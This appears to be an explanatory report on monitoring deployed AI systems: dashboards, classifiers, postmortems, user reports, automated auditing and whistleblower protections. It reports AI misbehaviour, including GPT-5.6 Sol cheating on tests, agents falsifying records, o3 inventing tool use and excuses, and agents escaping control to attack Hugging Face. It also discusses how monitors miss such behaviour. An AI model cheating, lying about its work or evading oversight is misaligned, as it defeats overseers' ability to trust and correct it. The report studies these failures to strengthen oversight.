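In a hypothetical set of ten long tasks, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the four tasks it cheated on are left out.

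Counting cheating as failure gives the model credit only for work it did properly, but it might have been able to do some of the other tasks without cheating. If cheating counts as success, the score measures something other than skill at the task. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Under all three methods, undetected cheating counts as honest success.

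METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

### What readers and scanners miss

Many of UK AISI's transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. If all 6,390 were 10,000 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Scanning is much cheaper. UK AISI paid about £30 to run one scanner over 90 transcripts, so scanning all 6,390 at the same rate would cost about £2,100 per scanner. It ran its language-model scanners on only a subset and spot-checked the scanners' output, and it says a proper statistical check would have been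 better.

A scanner reports only what its instructions describe. One that looks for refusals won't flag an agent that refunded the wrong customer. The tester can add an "other" category for anything odd, or run an open-ended audit like the one OpenAI used to find calculator hacking. She should also keep reading a few random transcripts that no scanner has flagged.

Neither a person nor a scanner can judge what the record leaves out. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their 150 runs, one language model found 8 successes among the runs recorded as failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Agents can also falsify part of the record, as they did in one 2026 investigation.

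METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR says it could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It doesn't think an ordinary evaluation before release could settle whether they had, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

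## Setting up and reading a monitoring dashboard

The parcel company is ready to give its repaired assistant to every customer. Its staff can't read 100,000 conversations a week, but a scanner can check them as they arrive and a dashboard can chart the results. Its old dashboard, which tracked refunds and satisfaction, missed the bad update. To improve on it, the company has to decide what to log, what to classify, how to average the results, where to set the threshold and who receives the alert.

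### From the log to the alert

The log has to include the conversation, the delivery record as it stood at the time, and whether the assistant's lookup worked. It should also include details that seem to have little to do with behaviour, such as the model version and the server that handled the request, because a fault may affect only some versions or servers. Collecting this is hard when a service runs on many machines with separate logs, a barrier that Rao and colleagues found in both their workshops and the literature. Fuller logs also expose more of the customers' private information.

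Agents need still more logging. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that ordinary security tools, which monitor a company's networks, devices and user accounts, may miss a change in a model's behaviour, an agent's unauthorised action, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. One recommendation was to record what happens in the model's reasoning as well.

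Next, the company decides what to look for in the logs. A program can count refunds and failed lookups directly, but a person or an automated judge has to decide whether the assistant agreed before checking. Companies may be tempted to chart whatever is easiest to count, which participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues called the streetlight effect. Customer ratings are easy to collect, for example, but one participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Judgements also need checking against correct answers, which may arrive late or never in live use. For example, a parcel that a customer reports missing on Monday may turn up at a neighbour's house on Thursday.

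Calculating an average requires choosing a denominator and a period. The bad update raised the acceptance rate for false complaints from 5% to 30%, which is much easier to notice than the same change measured as a share of all conversations, from 0.1% to 0.6%. A shorter period reveals a sudden fault sooner but varies more by chance. The company receives about 12 false complaints an hour, so accepting just one or two would move an hourly rate from 0% to 8% or 17%, and this would often happen with nothing wrong.

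An alert's threshold depends on how much the metric normally varies. The original assistant accepts an average of 100 false complaints a week, and chance typically moves that count by about 10. An alert set at 130 would go off by chance about once every ten years. After the bad update, the week's count would have passed 130 on the second day.

To set an alert for abnormal values, the company has to know what normal is, and some workshop participants asked whether anybody had established a baseline at all. An alert that compares each week only with the week before can also miss a slow decline, such as a problem rate that rises from 5% to 6% and eventually to 10%. The company should keep a fixed reference from a period that somebody has checked by hand.

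Finally, an alert doesn't stop anything by itself, so it has to reach someone who can act on it. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The parcel company could name a manager for each shift and let her switch refunds back to manual approval.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published examples, so their report shows what practitioners find difficult but not how often dashboards fail for each reason. Detailed public accounts of such failures are rare, but Anthropic has published one.

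### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude gave some users worse answers in August and early September 2025. The causes were in the software and servers that run the models. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own adjustments.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that allowed inputs of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At first, this affected 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

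The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips made models occasionally choose tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic introduced at about the same time. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks from the most likely ones. To save time, the software found these with an approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but the engineers removed the workaround because they believed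 they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic struggled to tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. When they spiked on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Anthropic reversed the change behind the second fault on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, though the correction didn't reach every platform until 18 September. It reversed the change behind the third fault on 4 September for Haiku 3.5. After noticing user reports that fitted the same fault in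 Opus 3, it reversed the change there on 12 September.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also try the system themselves, and a small group of users gets each change first. These checks did not reveal the problem in time. According to the postmortem, one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still do well on an evaluation. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random inconsistency.

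Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, and the engineers needed those conversations to reproduce the faults. Most users would probably want to keep the rules despite this drawback.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that it says better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It added a check for unexpected characters before deployment, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their descriptions and examples had helped isolate the faults. Anthropic didn't say in the postmortem how many of the three faults the new evaluations would have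 caught. Users complained about Claude Code again in 2026.

Some engineers outside Anthropic thought it was relying on the wrong kind of test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes one, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code) and by a plan to rely even more on evaluations. He has a point about the third fault, since a unit test could have compared the approximate method with the exact one. But that fault appeared only in certain configurations, which a unit test might not have included, and a test of how the software chooses tokens wouldn't have caught the misrouting.

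### How an average hides a fault

The postmortem doesn't give success rates for misrouted requests, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose 80% of requests normally succeed, but only 60% of misrouted ones do. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points, to 79.84%.

The number of requests that an overseer needs in each of two groups to detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ is about

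n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a test with 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

| Comparison | Success rates | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, before and after 0.8% are misrouted | 80% and 79.84% | about 980,000 |
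| All requests, before and after 16% are misrouted | 80% and 76.8% | about 2,600 |
| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 80% and 60% | about 80 |

Detecting the fault takes more than 10,000 times as many requests when the misrouted requests are mixed with all the others, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A popular service may handle 980,000 requests quickly, but somebody has to determine which of them succeeded. Even then, users' tasks could easily change enough from one week to the next to move the success rate by 0.16 points.

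If the log records which server handled each request, a sample of 10,000 would include about 80 misrouted ones, enough for the last comparison. Nobody at Anthropic had reason to suspect those servers at first, so the software would have to compare every group of servers routinely. With 50 groups and a 5% significance level, an overseer should expect two or three false alarms each time it runs. Dividing the 5% by 50 gives a stricter level of 0.1% for each comparison but raises the number of requests needed per group from about 80 to about 170, which is still very few.

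The percentage of requests affected by a fault can also understate how many users it affects. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one going wrong (1 − 0.992^45). Anthropic reports that the misrouting affected about 30% of active Claude Code users at least once during the period. But the misrouting wasn't random, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had persistent problems while others saw none, which a dashboard could show by counting users with several failures.

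An overseer can sometimes count a specific symptom instead of relying on the average. For example, Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to a question in English. If the second fault had put them in one answer in 10,000, a check of 30,000 answers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. This method only works if somebody thinks of the symptom first.

### When most alerts are false

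A classifier that looks for a specific rare behaviour can swamp the people who read its alerts. Suppose the behaviour has a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations:

- 100 contain the behaviour, and the classifier flags 90 of them
- 999,900 don't, and the classifier flags 9,999 of those.

Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flags are correct, even though the classifier judges about 99% of conversations correctly. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would add only ten true flags, while cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. An overseer choosing between two classifiers for a rare behaviour should therefore usually compare their false-positive rates first.

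At three minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 500 hours, and only about one flag in 112 would be a real case. After a few days of harmless conversations, a reviewer might well start to skim. If she then dismissed half of the flagged real cases, the company would find 45 out of 100, although the classifier's sensitivity would still be 90%.

One remedy is to put a second, more careful classifier between the first one and the reviewer. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it passes on 81 true flags and about 100 false ones. Nearly half of the conversations the reviewer sees would then be real cases, but nine more real cases would be missed. However, two language models may misread a conversation in the same way. If the second classifier also flagged 20% of the conversations that the first had wrongly flagged, about 2,000 false flags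 would get through and only 4% of the remaining flags would be right.

The company can also rank flags by severity, so that a wrongly refunded laptop comes before a wrongly refunded phone case. This makes good use of a reviewer's first hour, but the reviewer may not get to a serious case that the classifier ranks too low.

Neither remedy finds the ten cases that the first classifier missed. Random audits of unflagged conversations also give little information about something this rare. By the rule of three, an audit that found no cases in 3,000 unflagged conversations would still be consistent with up to 990 missed cases in the million, when there are only 100 real cases in total. Random audits are much better at finding common problems that nobody has built a classifier for.

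The company could check the classifier's sensitivity by planting known examples. If it inserted 100 realistic false complaints and the classifier caught 90, the true sensitivity would probably be between about 82% and 95%, provided the planted complaints resembled real ones. Staff could also read extra conversations that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely.

The US government now recommends testing monitors too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It lists validating and securing monitors as a separate practice from monitoring for unexpected activity. A monitor that passes one check still needs retesting, because users and attackers change what they do. NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic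 of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

### Grouping conversations without preset categories

An overseer can look for problems that no classifier is designed to detect by grouping similar conversations and examining the groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose.

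In Clio, a language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and a standard algorithm groups the answers. A model then writes a title and summary for each group based on examples from it. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, and an analyst can browse them by size, growth or other features. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

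Researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Grouping conversations can reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single one. Clio found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so a classifier that judged them one at a time would have found no violations. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer, because its staff doubted they had anticipated every risk.

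Tamkin and colleagues also used the groups to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material. This is an easy way to find systematic errors among thousands of flags, but it assumes Claude's ratings are correct, so it can't reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers share.

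Clio can't replace classifiers for rare behaviour. It finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for a single case of extreme misuse. In ordinary research, it also drops small groups to protect privacy. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, so Clio normally wouldn't show it. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum, lets staff trace results to individual accounts, and restricts who can see the results.

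In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for about 250,000 conversations and received only the resulting groups and counts. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers had first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users bring different kinds of work.

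The privacy protection is also open to attack. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from such summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the three groups' results and failed, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

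The appendix also warns against treating the groups as measurements. If the model has to say what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. It can also exaggerate, describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and a group's size may depend on how the model happened to phrase its answers. The 2024 accuracy figures were for conversation topics, and the original paper didn't validate questions about the model's behaviour. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for counting, and open-ended groups for understanding what each category contains.

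If the parcel company grouped its conversations by topic, honest and false reports of missing parcels would end up together. It would learn more by asking, for each conversation, what the assistant did before offering a refund, with "nothing unusual" as a permitted answer. One group might then be titled "refunded without opening the delivery record". Staff could read some of those conversations and build a classifier for the behaviour, which they would need to measure how often it happened.

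## Collecting reports from testers, users and staff

The parcel company knew what to look for in its conversations only because a clerk had told a colleague about four refunds. If the colleague wants to check her report two weeks later, he has to find those four conversations among roughly 200,000, and the company may have updated the assistant since then.

### What to write down

An informal signal is much more useful if somebody else can check it. The clerk needs to give the exact example, the version of the assistant, the date, and what she expected it to do. Her report might look like this:

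| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Example | The full conversation, with its reference number |
| Version | The assistant's version and settings |
| Date | Thursday, 2.10 pm |
| What happened | It apologised and refunded £35 without opening the delivery record |
| What she expected | It would open the record, see the customer's signature and ask about it |
| How often | Four times since Monday, in about 60 disputes she handled |

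People often leave what they expected out of their reports because it seems obvious. But someone reading a report that mentions only a polite apology and a refund won't know that anything went wrong.

Engineers usually get much less than this. In *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer calls the company's coding agent, Codex, "progressively awful". The customer writes that rival products give a great answer to the same question in under 30 seconds, while Codex takes five minutes and gives a vague one. An engineer could have learned a lot from this comparison if the customer had included the question and the answers.

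Customers can't know some details, such as which server handled their request, so the software has to attach them to the report. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI rebuilt Codex's feedback command to do this. Users choose between "bug", "good result", "bad result" and "other", and add a comment. Engineers can then trace the conversation through the company's systems to the exact hardware that ran the model. With this and other new tools, the team began sorting more than 100 reports a day.

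### Testers and staff who use the system

Expert testers know how earlier models behaved and can follow up anything odd, so they may notice a change in manner that no evaluation covers. Some did this when they said GPT-4o felt slightly off. Their usual mistake is to treat what they found as typical. A tester who spends an afternoon provoking a model will see behaviour that few customers will, and her expectations can affect what she finds. She should record every prompt she tried, including those that produced nothing interesting. A colleague can then run them on the old and new versions and show her the answers without telling her which version each came from.

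Staff who use the system for real work every day for weeks can notice problems that appear only in long sessions, or that started on a particular morning. But they often run a different version from customers, and they learn to avoid requests that the system handles badly. Their reports should include the build and settings they were using, and when the same task last worked.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

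Users bring combinations of tasks, settings and habits that no developer would think to test. They also misjudge the causes of problems. A programmer whose project has doubled in size may blame the model for struggling with it. Someone who has just read many complaints will notice faults she would previously have ignored. It helps to ask users what has changed on their side.

Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models edit files and run commands for programmers. In March 2026 users began to complain that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which altered the models themselves:

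| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning after a break | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

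The first change was deliberate. At the "high" setting, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Its tests had shown that medium was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. Anthropic restored the high default after more customers said they would rather have better answers by default and choose the faster setting for simple jobs. In this case, Anthropic knew about the loss of quality from its evaluations, but they couldn't show how much customers would mind.

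The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, the software deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude worked with less and less record of what it was trying to do. Anthropic thinks the same bug explains why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. Code reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automatic test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug.

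The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from its instructions to see what each one did, and tested the models on a wider range of tasks than before. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower because of the instruction to write less, and Anthropic withdrew it immediately.

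Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. It helps to explain this that the faults affected different people at different times. The first would not have affected programmers who had set the reasoning back to high, and the second would have affected only programmers who took a break of at least an hour. None of the three changes was in effect from 10 to 16 April, so a customer could have seen Claude Code recover and then deteriorate again within a week. Customers' accounts of what was wrong and when it started would therefore have differed, even if all were accurate.

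InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that staff were also using different builds from customers. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the second fault harder to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also hid the fault in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use exactly what customers use, which is sensible but might not have been enough in this case.

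Anthropic says that people who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online made the fixes possible. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, which contained 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, although the symptoms match. A count like hers is much harder to dismiss as normal variation than a complaint that Claude feels careless.

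Other outside figures were less informative. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a security executive said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article doesn't explain how the team combined defects, security problems and completed tasks into one number. It also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point gap between two different models is very weak evidence that Claude Code got worse in March.

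According to Nolan, Anthropic's early responses implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some customers said they felt "gaslit". This is a bad way to collect evidence, because people who expect to be dismissed may not bother to prepare a careful example.

Complaints also come mostly from people who are watching the AI work, so an overseer who relies on them will hear least about uses where nobody checks the output. A user quoted by InfoQ observed that drops in quality are obvious in a conversation, but that in an automated series of tasks nobody may notice until three tasks later.

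Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. For any change that might reduce quality, it has promised to release the change gradually and observe it for longer.

### When users think a model is getting worse

In 2023 many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, thought it was getting worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, replied that each version was smarter than the last and suggested that heavy users were noticing faults they had missed before.

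That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published results that appeared to prove the users right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But they had tested it only on primes, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored 0%. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both programs would score 50%. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added non-primes, they found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none. GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but both versions were poor at recognising primes.

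The study also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this didn't show a loss of programming skill. But a company that fed GPT-4's answers straight into other software would have had a real fault to report. At least on this evidence, the 2023 alarm about GPT-4's abilities was false, but users had good reason to think its behaviour had changed.

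OpenAI investigated a later wave of complaints much more thoroughly. In September and October 2025, more and more users reported that Codex was performing badly. Tibo writes that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics immediately showed a problem. OpenAI still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. They moved every employee to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 optional settings that could have affected results, and tested possible causes one at a time.

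They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They did find several smaller problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it.
- When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. More sessions were doing this, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary.
- A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
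- When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which could lose work if something interrupted it.

Complaints about speed were partly right, because although average delays had improved, in some of the reported sessions the model kept retrying a task and waiting longer each time. The engineers ruled out several possible causes of the decline, including two months of changes to Codex's instructions. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, which did better with simpler setups in OpenAI's evaluations, so the added tools may have caused some of the decline.

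OpenAI's finding of no large fault had limits. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, a user, describes a fault that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before it published its findings. According to Fitch, programs that Codex started could lose some of the user's settings and fall back on something slower, with no obvious error message. He says the fault appeared only in the released version and only on computers set up in certain ways. He sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements on 8 January 2026, and dates the fix to the next day.

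This fault didn't exist in September, so it can't explain that month's complaints. But an unusually careful search had missed it, and one complete report was enough to get it fixed.

### Outside researchers and the o3 study

Outside researchers can ask questions that a developer had no reason to ask, and they don't have a launch date to meet. But they often work with limited access, so they may test a version or a set of tools that customers never get. They also have an incentive to publish the most striking conversation they found. Readers need to know the prompts, the settings, which tools the model had, and how many attempts failed to produce the behaviour.

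In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI model. Transluce's testers started by talking to o3 and noticed that it claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it gave a user a large number and described checks that supposedly proved it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

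A benchmark that scores only the final answer would have marked the number wrong but missed the invented checks. To count such claims, the testers had another language model hold many more conversations with o3, used software to find and group the false claims, and did the same with other OpenAI models. The models that reason before answering were more likely than the company's ordinary GPT models to claim they had used tools they didn't have.

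Because the conversations were designed to provoke such claims, Transluce's counts are better for comparing models than for estimating how often customers would see the problem. Users soon had similar experiences. thezvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* quotes Peter Wildeford, who found o3 smarter than any other model he had used but disliked that it tried to "sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". That fits Transluce's finding, although he doesn't say how many drafts there were.

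People outside a company sometimes discover a problem because it affects them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs. A company that tests powerful agents needs an address where outsiders can report problems, and someone to read the reports.

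### Automated open-ended auditing

Transluce's second step, in which one model questions another, has become a standard method. Anthropic released a free tool for it, Petri, in October 2025. The researcher writes a short description of a situation. An "auditor" model then plays the users and imitates the tools over many turns, adapting to what the target model does. A "judge" model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception, and Petri summarises them. The researcher spends only minutes trying out an idea.

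The parcel company could ask the auditor to play a customer who insists that a signed-for parcel never came and gets more upset with each reply. The customer could instead be friendly, or claim to be a manager. Petri's auditor can invent situations that no customer has yet produced, whereas OpenAI's audit can find new problems in replayed conversations.

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* says Petri's first tests covered 14 leading models and found behaviours including deception and whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to someone else. Anthropic says UK AISI used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

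Later versions of Petri deal with some of the weaknesses. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 situations and new measures to stop models recognising the test. In May 2026 Anthropic passed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, alongside the release of version 3.0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). This version separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each separately. Anthropic has also released Bloom, a related tool for automated behavioural evaluations (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, December 2025).

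People still have to choose which situations to explore and, as with any scanner, tell the judge what to look for. They also have to read the high-scoring transcripts and decide whether the behaviour is bad. For example, a judge can record that a model reported its user's fraud to the authorities, but people disagree about whether a model should do this.

As with other searches for failures, the share of bad transcripts doesn't show how common a problem is in use. If 30 of the parcel company's 100 audits end in a wrongful refund, its staff still have to look at real conversations to learn how often customers get one.

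### Staff who are worried about a decision

Sometimes an employee's concern is about how the company handles its evidence, which dashboards don't show. She may know that a planned test never took place, that managers changed a threshold after seeing the result, or that a launch went ahead over a colleague's objection.

A staff member who reports a decision she disagrees with may not have seen the evidence that persuaded the people in charge, and she may believe she was ignored when they considered her argument and rejected it. A checkable report would name the decision, its date and who made it, list the documents available at the time, and say what she thinks should have happened. It should also separate what she saw from what colleagues told her.

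People who make these reports can lose their jobs or a great deal of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

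California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly fills this gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a company covered by the law can report a violation of it, including a false public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risks. Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell the board about reports and responses every quarter.

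The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, requiring a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons such as biological ones, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. An engineer who thinks her company is about to release a model that flatters vulnerable users into bad decisions would probably have to show that she reasonably suspected a breach of some other law.

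LawAI lists further weaknesses. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often hire them for red teaming and safety evaluations. The law doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes public, even in an emergency. A company may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few employees can use the channel. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, although the employee can also sue. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong, since employees can now report some dangers that they previously couldn't, but the law still doesn't protect many of the people who test models.

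A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it is to judge these cases from outside. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

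Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the researchers' claim that they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's reply that it had found a breach going beyond what the letter described. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Colleagues who don't know what they're allowed to share may decide that it's safer to say less to outside evaluators. SB 53 offers them little reassurance, because it protects reports to managers, certain colleagues, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to private evaluators such as METR.

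The warnings with the most visible effect so far have been public. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, members of both US parties called for new rules, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). His warning drew attention to a general danger, but such a warning is much harder to check than a report about a particular test or launch.

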